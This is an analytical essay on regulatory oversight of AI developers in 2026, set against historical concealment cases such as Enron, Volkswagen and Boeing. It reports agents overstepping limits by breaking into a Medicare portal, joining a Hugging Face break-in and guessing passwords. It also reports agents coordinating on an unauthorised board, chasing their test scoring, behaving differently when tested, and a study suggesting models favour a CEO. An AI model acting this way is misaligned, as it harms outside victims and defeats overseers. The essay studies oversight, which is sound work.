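Britain's AISI has no more legal power than its American counterpart, but it seems to use its access better. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their 2026 models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that the American institute found. AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

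The EU has enforcement powers but may lack the staff and expertise to use them well. The AI Office gained these powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has since sent more than 30. But the AI researcher Harshvardhan Pandit told ZDFheute that the unit responsible needs many more people and more technical expertise. The EU's cybersecurity agency, which tests the most important models, waited months for access because of American export controls. An EU official also told AFP that Europe's dependence on the United States influences enforcement, so the EU may also be less willing to enforce its rules.

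### What an outside evaluator sees

An outside evaluator usually gets a nearly finished model for a few weeks. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, mentions that METR, a non-profit evaluator, had access to unreleased models from four companies for a month in spring 2026. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch and found a "universal jailbreak", a way of getting past the model's safeguards on many subjects at once. Such testing is useful and requires access only to the model.

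Evaluators do not normally see the training runs, in which a developer gives a model an enormous number of tasks. They also do not normally see the systems that the company's own staff use, or the logs of what those systems did. The logs matter because a result can look right when the method was wrong. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of agents, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Checking the final booking would show that the agent succeeded, but only the full record of its steps would show whether it made a serious mistake along the way.

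Internal deployment means using an AI system inside the company that built it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* explains that companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that an internal system may be able to read the company's code, change it and start new training runs. These versions have no release dates and staff can adjust them continually, so an assessment made in March may describe a system nobody uses by May. Officials also cannot get hold of an unreleased system to test it the way the US road safety agency can crash-test a production car and publish the result.

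Even what evaluators do see has become harder to interpret. Developers and outside researchers have reported that some models behave differently when they detect a test. Ordinary details can reveal one, such as an invented company name or an overly obvious temptation. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests, but a model can learn to detect tests during training without anyone intending it.

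Suppose a model breaks its rules in 2% of ordinary tasks but in only 0.2% of tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of an evaluator's tests, the evaluator will measure a rate of 1.1%. If it recognises 95% of them, the measured rate falls to about 0.3%, though the model is no safer. Evaluators can try to make tests more realistic, but records of what the model did in real use are a better check, and those records belong to the developer.

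Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, uses the term "verification asymmetry" for the growing gap between what AI can do and what people can check. He contrasts the break-ins with the new mathematical results that an OpenAI system produced that summer, which came with proofs that others could check independently. A claim that a model will stay inside its test environment has no such proof. Taylor wants public, standardised testing tools that include formal checks of reasoning. He set up the American centre and now runs an AI company, so he has relevant experience and a commercial interest.

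### The Medicare portal

Documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November 2026 show that news of one incident spread slowly, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates.

OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get unpublished data from a government health statistics agency. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, where it found a way to run commands on the server without a password and retrieved public and non-public data.

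OpenAI found the breach only when it searched its old records after the Hugging Face break-in. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first read the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email.

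The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It then knew for at least 29 days before telling Australia. Officials took the remaining nine days to pass the message on.

OpenAI says the agent reached no patient records or personal information. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email.

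Before August, OpenAI had almost no data on the breaches, and neither did the government. A penalty for lying to regulators would not have helped, because the company did not know about the breaches and needed a reason to look for them. Once it started looking, it found more. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which agents had acted in unintended ways. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company now monitors models in training in real time and that an alarm sounds if one uses the internet in a way it should not. With that system in place, OpenAI warned the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

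The search also shows that a regulator given all the records would still lack the resources to examine them. OpenAI was reviewing around 50 petabytes of data. If that were all plain text, a person reading a page a minute without a break would need nearly 50 million years. OpenAI instead uses its own models and about 7,000 specialised processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, the American centre's annual budget would last about 20 days.

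Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had checked hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no Australian cases. This may well be true, but no Australian agency could verify this.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, could at least see that someone had attacked it. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company announced it on 16 July. On 20 July, four days after the public learned of the attack, OpenAI concluded that its own agents, which it had been testing on hacking tasks, were probably responsible.

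On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports of their own. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test scored them.

To reach findings like these, an investigator needs records of what the agents wrote to one another and how they reasoned, and testing a model for a month isn't enough. METR could study such records only because OpenAI cooperated. OpenAI deserves some credit for that, since earlier firms in this position mostly fought to keep outsiders away from their records. But its cooperation was voluntary, and another developer could refuse or share only the logs that suit it.

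European officials have a legal right to request information, but in November they were still trying to establish basic facts about incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Both companies had given the Commission documents voluntarily, but the AI Office thought them insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* lists these as how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had since changed.

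Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Portuguese journalists that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that her officials did not have a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

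Other developers had similar incidents. Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test, after guessing passwords that it treated as part of the exercise (Soares, 2026, in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). As with the Medicare portal, the harm occurred outside the developer's own systems, so a victim with good defences had some chance of noticing. If an agent misbehaved entirely within its developer's network, there would be no outside victim to notice.

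### New duties and what they leave out

Since the start of 2026 developers have acquired several new duties and made several new promises.

| Measure | What developers must do, or promise to do | What outsiders still do not get |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, send officials summaries of the risks from internal use | The test data behind the summaries |
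| EU AI Act, enforceable for these models since August 2026 | Assess and reduce risks, use outside experts to test, monitor models on the market, report serious incidents | Detailed reports on models that are not on the market |
| White House evaluation framework, August 2026 | Voluntary tests of models' hacking ability | The framework itself and its measures |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Any stated way for the government to check compliance |
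| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Register, report incidents within 72 hours, send summaries of the risks from internal use | A list of the internal systems that exist |

The European law exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers models under test. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* partly agreed, saying the Commission will not apply the rules during testing but will apply them if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Developers may dispute even that in court. If the official's reading holds, the EU can act after an escape but may have no firm right to inspect a test environment beforehand, when an inspection would do the most good.

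American state laws mention internal use directly, but *Internal Deployment Gaps* points out that they apply to systems a company uses "extensively" and do not define the word. They also do not say which changes to a system require a new report between the regular summaries. California's law protects whistleblowers, but New York's, as the governor signed it in December 2025, does not. Neither law provides for independent verification.

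The Medicare breach illustrates the circular problem from the opening section, in which officials can't ask about a system they don't know exists. Before 10 September, an Australian official could have asked OpenAI about ChatGPT without learning anything about the agent that had entered the Medicare portal, because the agent was not a product. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials request a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which is more than any American law now allows. But officials would first have to know which company to ask, and the bill provides no enforcement for systems that a company never releases.

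This problem is serious but solvable. A regulator can ask every developer to list all its systems above a certain size, released or not, even if the regulator doesn't already know of any. Insiders can also come forward, and the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. The regulator must still find out whether the answers are true. The arithmetic is the same as in the filter example. If reporting an incident would delay a new model and cost OpenAI €200 million, the EU's maximum fine of about €400 million would deter concealment only if the chance of discovery were at least 50%. For the Medicare breach, on Kwon's own evidence, the chance was probably much lower. OpenAI reported the breach anyway, so companies are evidently not motivated only by fear of fines.

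The voluntary American measures rely entirely on such motives. The White House finished its evaluation framework on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the measures or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework covers models' hacking powers, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), so other dangers fall outside it.

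On 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the accord with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". According to its text, turning the steps into law may make sense over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In early December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they aim to have a board committee review compliance (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). These dates make it easier for outsiders to notice a broken promise, but not to judge the quality of the auditor.

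### Who should check the developers

One proposal is to put independent evaluators inside the companies, where they could see training runs and logs. Anthropic committed to this in September, and OpenAI promised to match it. This would fill more of the data gap than any law in the table. But the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit outside evaluators' access and dismiss them. Boeing's delegated engineers also had excellent access, and most of what they knew stayed inside the company. An embedded evaluator would need the right to report outside the company without its permission, and some protection against dismissal for doing so.

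Members of Congress have drafted a bill under which the American centre would license private auditors and each frontier developer would have to have a licensed auditor. The draft would not require developers to follow their auditors' recommendations. It also does not specify the criteria auditors would use to assess a company. Facebook's privacy assessments achieved little partly because Facebook had written the criteria.

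Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks this standard is what's missing. California registered its auditors in September, he writes, but they have nothing to inspect against. He proposes copying how international accounting developed its standards. In 1973 the profession set up a committee to write them, and ran it as a private body for a quarter of a century. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed, so in 2001 it became a board independent of the industry, with full-time members paid by a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but has had no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

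This is the most developed of the proposals, and it would deal with the problem of firms writing their own tests. But in accounting, independence took 28 years and came only because a regulator insisted. Independent standards also do not guarantee honest accounts, since Lehman designed Repo 105 around a rule from America's accounting standards board. Accountants at least agreed on what a debt was, but nobody yet has a settled way to measure whether an AI model is safe.

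The US Treasury favours an industry self-regulator that would report to a Treasury official. It would be modelled on FINRA, which licenses and disciplines American stockbrokers. Member firms would pay for it and could supply expertise that the state can't afford. But FINRA has thousands of members, whereas there are perhaps half a dozen frontier developers. If each paid a sixth of the budget, the self-regulator would find it hard to act against any of them.

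Others want a new public agency. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a pause in development until one exists, and Senator John Thune wants an office that could block a model's release. Gadinis objects that any official with this power would exercise it on the president's behalf, because since the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House and the president can fire agency heads at will.

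A president with a formal veto over AI models could use it to punish one company and favour another. Recent events support this concern. The White House reportedly removed the director of the American testing centre, who had worked at Anthropic, partly out of hostility to that company. Transformer describes the decision to block Anthropic's models as the outcome of a struggle for influence among people close to the president. A government that can demand access to every advanced model may also want the models for itself. Secrecy makes such abuse harder to detect, and Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argues that the administration is already treating model safety as a matter of national security that requires executive discretion and secrecy. Others think the centre's move towards the White House could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

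These objections are much stronger against a licensing power than against a duty to disclose. A law that makes every developer report a break-in within 72 hours gives a president little room to misuse it, and OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would support mandatory reporting. But if the law required only disclosure, officials would hear about an accident without being able to prevent the next one. Volkswagen confessed only when regulators threatened to stop its sales.

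## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A disclosure law for AI developers would help only if officials who learned of a danger were able and willing to act on it, and in older industries they often were not. The table compares thirteen episodes. The "main obstacle" is whatever kept the responsible regulator from acting sooner, and some cells list two obstacles because the main one changed as facts came out.

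| Case | Hidden facts | How long | Main obstacle | Who exposed them | What narrowed the gap | Has it lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG's swaps | Cash AIG would owe if bond prices fell | About 3 years | Skill, then will | Trading partners demanding cash | Compulsory swap reports | Yes, but the data were poor for a decade |
| Enron's partnerships | Debts and losses | At least a year | Resources | A newspaper | Stricter audit standard, 2002 | Auditors exposed more frauds up to 2004 |
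| Lehman's Repo 105 | Up to $50 billion of assets and debt | At least three quarters | Data | Bankruptcy examiner | Data on private repos, from 2024 | The collecting agency is losing most of its staff |
| German banks' risk models | Default risk on company loans | Several years | Skill and resources | Academics with central bank records | Floor under model-based capital | Phasing in until 2030 |
| JPMorgan's London trades | Size and risk of a portfolio | Over a year | Data, then will | Rival traders and the press | Fines, return to the old risk model | New US trading rules pending in mid-2026 |
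| Vioxx | Heart attacks and deaths | About 4 years | Authority, and data on deaths | Merck's later trial, then lawsuits | Power to order label changes, 2007 | Yes, though many follow-up studies run late |
| Paxil | Failed trial, suicidal behaviour | About 3 years for the failure, 14 for the full harms | Will | A state lawsuit, then academics | Compulsory posting of results, 2007 | Yes, but without fines |
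| Tamiflu | Full reports of eight trials | 10 years | Data, for outside reviewers | Academics | EU release of trial reports | Suspended in 2018, resumed in 2023 |
| Volkswagen | Software that weakened emission controls | About 7 years | Data and skill | University engineers measuring exhaust | Road tests | Yes |
| Boeing's MCAS | Its extended power and single sensor | Over 2 years | Data, then will | A crash | Law limiting delegation, 2020 | Yes, but Boeing regained some delegated work in 2025 |
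| Facebook | Users' data passed to a political firm | Over a year | Data | Journalists, then a former employee | Assessor who gathers evidence | Yes, with Meta in court over changes |
| Uber's Greyball | Real cars, from inspectors | Over 2 years | Data | A newspaper | Uber's promise to stop | Depends on Uber |
| OpenAI's Medicare breach | An agent's entry into a government server | 83 days | Data, which OpenAI also lacked | OpenAI, after searching its records | OpenAI's real-time monitoring | Too early to tell |

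Several cells in the table are judgement calls. Enron's row lists "resources" as the cause because the SEC had not reviewed the company's annual reports for three years, but the notes in those reports conveyed so little that "data" would also be defensible.

### Which obstacle mattered most

A lack of data held regulators back in nine of the thirteen cases, a lack of authority or will in five (AIG, JPMorgan, Vioxx, Paxil and Boeing), a lack of skill in three and a lack of resources in two.

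In the five cases where authority or will was missing, the regulator knew enough to act in time to limit the harm. More experts might have changed the 2007 review of AIG's swaps, but they would not have helped in the spring of 2008, when the OTS had already downgraded AIG and then let it miss its deadline.

It is hard, though, to separate a regulator's lack of expertise from its lack of will to act. The FAA kept the MAX flying partly because its staff assumed that 99 crews in 100 would handle the fault, and someone who knew more about how pilots react might have pushed harder to ground it. But an agency can also have the expertise and not act on it. The FDA's own statistician argued against approving Aduhelm, and senior officials approved it anyway.

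The count probably understates how often regulators lacked resources. The FAA handed the MCAS documents to Boeing partly because it was short of engineers, but the table records that case as a lack of data. The count also overstates how often regulators lacked data, because cases like these become famous when someone has hidden something.

The order of causes is different in a set of cases chosen for the harm they did. In *Learning from Regulatory Disasters* (2014), the legal scholar Julia Black compared five: the explosion at New Zealand's Pike River coal mine, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a British fuel depot fire, the rescue of the Royal Bank of Scotland, and an epidemic of leaky houses in New Zealand. Black does not rank the causes, but secrecy is a small part of her account. All five regulators lacked people with the right expertise, often because industry paid better. New Zealand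 had two mining inspectors for the whole country.

Politics also limited what regulators could do, and more data would have done little to help. The US agency that oversaw offshore drilling also collected the royalties, and when it tried to tighten its safety rules, the industry, Congress and the White House budget office blocked it. Britain's bank regulator had ample legal powers but felt constrained by politicians who wanted to protect London as a financial centre.

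Black also found that regulators failed to share what they knew. Two British agencies responsible for the fuel depot had incompatible software and mostly ignored their agreement to cooperate. The OTS did nothing with the Texas insurance regulator's warning about AIG. In some cases, then, part of the "data gap" was between public bodies.

Capture does not explain every failure of will. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, warn that people diagnose it far too readily. Their best example is an 1892 letter in which a railroad lawyer predicted that the new federal railroad commission would come to see things the railroads' way. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence of capture, although it records only the expectation of one man with a stake in the outcome. Of the five cases, Boeing's has the strongest evidence of capture, because FAA managers overruled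 their own specialists. In the Vioxx case, the FDA lacked the legal power to dictate a label, which is enough to explain much of the delay.

### Who brings hidden facts to light

The firm's main regulator was not the first to expose the facts in any of the thirteen cases. A larger sample does not support the strong conclusion that regulators are poor at detecting such facts.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) started with 2,171 lawsuits that American shareholders filed between 1996 and 2004. They kept suits against US companies with at least $750 million in assets and discarded weak cases, such as those that courts dismissed or that settled for under $3 million. That left 216 alleged frauds. They read about 800 news items on each to find out who had brought it to light. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street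 Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower.

Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have reason to hide their part in a scandal. The economists therefore credited them whenever bets against a company had jumped sharply in the three months before the news. In 152 cases the exposure came from someone other than the company's own management and board:

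- employees, 17%
- short sellers, 14.5%
- financial analysts, about 14%
- regulators of particular industries, 13%
- the media, 13%
- auditors, 10.5%
- the SEC, 7%

Most of the rest came from shareholders and their lawyers. If larger frauds count for more, the media's share rises to 24%.

Industry regulators and the SEC together exposed 20%, more than employees did. The thirteen cases don't show this because problems caught early rarely become scandals. The employees' share may be too low, since a journalist's story may have started with an employee's secret tip.

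Money and access explain much of the pattern. Under US law, someone who reports a fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of the money recovered. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, against 14% in other industries. Elsewhere, people who speak up usually lose more than they gain. Of the employees who exposed a fraud and gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change sharply. Half of the auditors who exposed a client lost the account that year, compared with about 15% of auditors who had missed a fraud. The economists found no detectable effect from the legal protection for whistleblowers that Congress passed in 2002.

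All of these cases are alleged frauds on investors, and nearly every suit settled without an admission of wrongdoing. The shares may be different for unsafe products, where a physical test can substitute for an informant.

### How much never comes out

Dyck, Morse and Zingales later estimated how many frauds go undetected. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023) used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, whose clients in 2001 included about a fifth of large American public companies. All of these companies had to find new auditors, who feared inheriting another Enron, while journalists and short sellers were looking for one.

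Suppose frauds that began before the collapse later come to light at 3% of Andersen's former clients and at 1% of other companies. If the two groups had cheated equally often, and the extra scrutiny found every fraud at Andersen's clients, then ordinary scrutiny finds one fraud in three:

detection rate = 1% ÷ 3% ≈ 33%.

The detection rate in the real figures was also about a third, with a plausible range of 24% to 45%. At that rate, about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. Two other measures gave higher detection rates, 47% for all types of securities fraud and 52% for cases in which the SEC took action over a company's accounts.

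The result holds only if Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures of misconduct and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse, although earlier researchers had found looser accounting among clients of its Houston office, which audited Enron. If Andersen's clients had cheated 50% more often than others, the true detection rate would be about 50%. But some frauds at Andersen's clients probably stayed hidden, which on its own would put the true rate below a third.

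The two studies together give a crude estimate of how often regulators expose fraud. Regulators exposed about 30 of the 216 known frauds, or 14%. If a third of all frauds come to light, regulators expose roughly 5% of the total.

The thirteen cases include only deceptions that became known, which weakens any lesson drawn from how they turned out. Volkswagen's cars left nitrogen oxides in the air, and AIG's trading partners wanted cash. A deception that leaves no physical trace and no outsider worse off is less likely to be discovered. Even among the known cases, the longest concealments were in drug trials, where a patient who does badly can't tell whether the drug or the illness is to blame.

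### What an agency learns from the firm

*The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, suggests how an honest agency can end up serving the firm it regulates. The paper models a legislature that decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm knows most about what different rules would do, and the agency can learn only by watching how the firm regulates itself. In the model, the rules move closer to what the firm wants as the subject becomes more complex, even if nobody bribes officials or offers them jobs.

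The model also predicts that a firm will do less to regulate itself if the agency's goals differ from its own, because the agency can use whatever the firm learns against it. Suppose a paint maker could spend $1 million finding out how much of a solvent its workers can safely breathe. If the answer would lead the agency to impose a limit costing $20 million, the firm has a reason not to do the research. Two former Meta researchers described something similar when they said that, after the Haugen leak, company lawyers discouraged research on harm to children.

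In a related model, *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication*, by Hakenes and Schnabel, puts more of the blame on officials' concern for their reputations. Banks can produce arguments too complicated for the regulator to follow, and the regulator approves weak banks rather than damage its reputation by admitting this. The examiners who accepted AIG's 99.85% confidence figure may not fit this model, because nothing in their report suggests that they knew they had misunderstood it.

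McCarty's model fits the FAA before the first MAX crash, when the agency relied on Boeing's own description to decide how much attention MCAS needed. It fits Volkswagen badly, because California's regulators had a source of information that the company did not control. *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013), an earlier chapter by McCarty, describes three positions on reform after the financial crisis: break up the big banks, leave the industry mostly alone, or keep its structure and strengthen the agencies. The third is a common compromise, and Congress broadly chose it. If McCarty's later model is right, an agency that still learns everything from the banks would gain little from more staff but would benefit from having its own loan records or measurements.

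### When the firm did not know either

At AIG, JPMorgan, Boeing, Facebook and OpenAI, senior people or the company as a whole did not know important facts about their own business. Black found the same at Pike River, where warnings were lost before they reached the board. A fine for lying does little in such cases, but a duty to investigate might help.

Some of this ignorance may have been exaggerated. An executive facing a congressional committee benefits from claiming not to have known, and the evidence that Boeing's chief engineer for the MAX didn't know is largely his own testimony. JPMorgan's spreadsheet mistake was also convenient, since it lowered the bank's measured risk. The evidence of ignorance is stronger for Facebook, which had no organised record of where its data went, and for OpenAI, which had to search its old logs.

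In other cases, including Volkswagen, Lehman, Uber and Enron, the firm knew and built its devices on purpose. Even so, some employees had doubts. Lehman's financial controller took his to two successive chief financial officers, so regulators would have gained more by reaching the right person inside the firm than by questioning its chief executive.

### How well the remedies lasted

Most of the new legal powers have survived, but agencies sometimes lack the will or the staff to use them. The FDA has lacked the will to use its power to impose fines, and the Office of Financial Research has lacked staff.

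Some remedies fail because they are too specific. A column from the Flight Safety Foundation (2009) argues that investigators learn to prevent the last catastrophe, so the next one in a well-regulated industry is always new. The 2020 aviation law, for example, makes manufacturers disclose systems that can change an aircraft's flight path automatically, but this does not address a failure such as four missing bolts. A road test for cars is broader because it can catch a cheat that raises emissions in normal driving, even if regulators have not anticipated how it works.

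Governments also repeal rules that record what they learned from past accidents. New Zealand replaced its detailed mining rules with general safety duties in the 1990s, before 29 men died at the Pike River mine in 2010. According to the inquiry that Black quotes, the old rules contained "many years of hard-won experience from past tragedies".

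## Whether superintelligent AI would widen the gap or change its kind

Regulators have so far dealt with firms made up of people, who talk, make mistakes and leave for other jobs. In most of the thirteen cases, outsiders learned the facts because someone did one of these things or because the wrongdoing left evidence outside the firm. A firm that used superintelligent AI for most of its work would need far fewer people, and those who remained would have expert help in hiding things. That would widen the gap in knowledge between firm and regulator, but it would change the kind of gap only if the AI also defeated the checks that have never required a regulator to be as clever as the firm.

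### How many people know a secret

Suppose, for illustration, that everyone who knows a firm's secret has a 1% chance of leaking it in any year, whatever the others do. If *n* people know, the chance that at least one leaks it within a year is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If each person who knows a secret independently has a 1% chance of revealing it each year, a secret shared by 100 people has about a 63% chance of coming out within a year, and one shared by five people about 5%. The chance reaches 50% after about eight months with 100 people and after nearly 14 years with five.

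Nobody knows how likely each insider is to leak in a given year, and colleagues who fear the same boss tend to keep quiet together. Volkswagen's record suggests that 1% may be too high. If 50 people had known about its test-detecting software, the secret would have had only a 3% chance of lasting seven years at that rate, yet university engineers exposed it, rather than an insider. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance of a leak within a year falls to about 10% for 100 people and 0.5% for five, so the smaller group is still more likely to keep the secret.

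In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove a check on political power. Anyone trying to seize a country has needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and the attempt could fail if enough of them refused. If AI can do their jobs and follows orders, a very small group could seize power without them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a regime can never be sure of its human supporters, but it could store a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its AI workforce from that copy.

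Hiding something from a regulator has usually required several people to cooperate. Lehman needed traders to move the bonds, accountants to record them as sales and lawyers to write an opinion, and its financial controller objected to two chief financial officers in turn. Obedient AI could do all of that work without objecting. Employees can also leave with what they know. Frances Haugen took Facebook's documents with her when she left, and Paul Christiano brought what he had learned at OpenAI to the American testing centre. Obedient AI would not resign, and a regulator cannot hire it away from the firm that controls it.

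Present models may already favour whoever supervises them. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) gave eight frontier models identical information about an investment and varied two sentences of their instructions, which stated whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor. The study concluded that the models acted to benefit the chief executive's personal incentives. The test was narrow, but the result suggests that a firm could influence its AI's loyalty just by changing a few sentences of its instructions.

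Short sellers, journalists and customers could still expose a firm with no insiders willing to talk, although some of them start from an employee's tip. Employees brought to light only about a sixth of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied.

AI agents also leave written records, whereas people can agree on a fraud in conversation. METR could reconstruct the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI's records held the agents' messages and reasoning. If a law made firms store such records with a third party, where whoever directs the agents could not delete them, investigators might get better evidence than most informants provide. Without such a law, an obedient AI would delete the records on request.

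### Fines when nobody is likely to talk

A fine deters a firm that cares only about money if the chance of detection times the penalty is at least the gain from the violation. Suppose a violation comes out only through a leak, and the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, as it is for AI developers in the EU. If 100 people know about the violation, the expected fine outweighs gains below about 1.9% of turnover. If only five know, it outweighs gains below about 0.15%. For a firm with a turnover of €13 billion, the largest gain the fine can deter falls from about €250 million to about €19 million. Lawmakers would have to raise the maximum fine to about 39% of turnover to restore the original deterrent.

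Few legislatures would accept a fine that large, and a firm might earn enough from superintelligent AI to pay it. Prison may work better, because a director who would accept a 5% chance of the company being fined may not accept a 5% chance of going to jail. It is also easier to establish who gave the order when the group is small, since no one can shift the blame to a department of 200.

Regulators can also punish a failure that is easier to see than the violation itself. For example, anyone can see when an entry in the drug-trial register is overdue. A law could similarly penalise firms for missing AI records without requiring officials to prove what the records contained.

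### Staff that a regulator cannot match

Firms already have a large advantage in working hours. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. UK AISI, the British institute that tests AI models, lists more than 100 technical staff. If 100 people work 40 hours a week and the agents never stop, the agents work about 1,260 hours for every hour the institute's staff work. The institute also has to cover every other developer.

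The comparison exaggerates the problem, because much of the agents' work is routine programming that no regulator needs to see. Anthropic's own staff don't see most of it either. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or roughly 21,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the system flags one or two of every 1,000 transcripts, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries a risk.

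Testing from outside can also be expensive. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, the British institute warned in July 2026 that cheap tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Some facts do not show up in outside tests at all. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this takes evidence from inside the companies.

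These are familiar gaps in resources and data, so money and legal access could narrow them. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give its embedded evaluators access comparable to its employees'. A superintelligent AI would add a skill gap that higher salaries could not close, because no one the regulator could hire would be able to do what the AI does.

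### Explanations that no human can follow

A diligent reader can follow a judge's 200-page opinion, even if it is difficult, because the judge and the reader have the same kind of mind. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, calls this "cognitive comparability" and argues that theories of government have always taken it for granted. Voters, courts and legislatures can hold officials to account only if they can assess the officials' reasons and results.

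Rost distinguishes two obstacles, opacity and incomprehensibility. Reasoning is opaque when people could understand it if they could see it, so disclosure solves the problem. For example, the developer of COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, kept its method secret, but any reviewer with statistical training could have assessed it if it had been disclosed. Reasoning is incomprehensible when people have full access to it and still cannot follow it, so disclosure doesn't help. If an AI is valuable because it reasons in ways people can't, forcing it to reason in ways they can would remove the advantage.

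If overseers could not understand an institution's work, separate safeguards would also fail together. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor, check the inflation figures and replace its leadership. Suppose three safeguards each miss a serious fault 30% of the time. If they are independent, all three miss it in 2.7% of cases. If they all depend on overseers being able to judge the institution's work, losing that ability can make them miss the same faults, and the figure rises towards 30%.

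Rost's test case, however, is an AI that holds public office. A regulator of firms oversees the people who give the AI its orders, and their motives are as easy to understand as Lehman's were. A court can understand an instruction to hide deaths in a clinical trial without following a superintelligent AI's chemistry. Rost's theory applies better to the firm's methods. If an AI designs a drug or a trading strategy for reasons that no human can follow, the firm's own managers can't explain it to a regulator even if they want to.

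A companion paper by Rost, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, looks for early signs of this in existing arrangements. It rates five, from American sentencing software to AI companies' voluntary promises, on six requirements such as accountability, and also rates nuclear inspection as a model for AI. The voluntary promises, which cover the most capable systems, do worst, but strain does not rise consistently with capability. The FDA, which has authorised more than 1,250 AI-enabled medical devices, shows the least strain, while the much simpler sentencing software shows as much as the EU's AI Act. Rost acknowledges that the ratings cannot show whether capable systems or weak institutions cause the strain, and a single person devised the scheme and gave all the ratings. So far, the FDA's result suggests that good institutions can make up for much of what regulators don't know.

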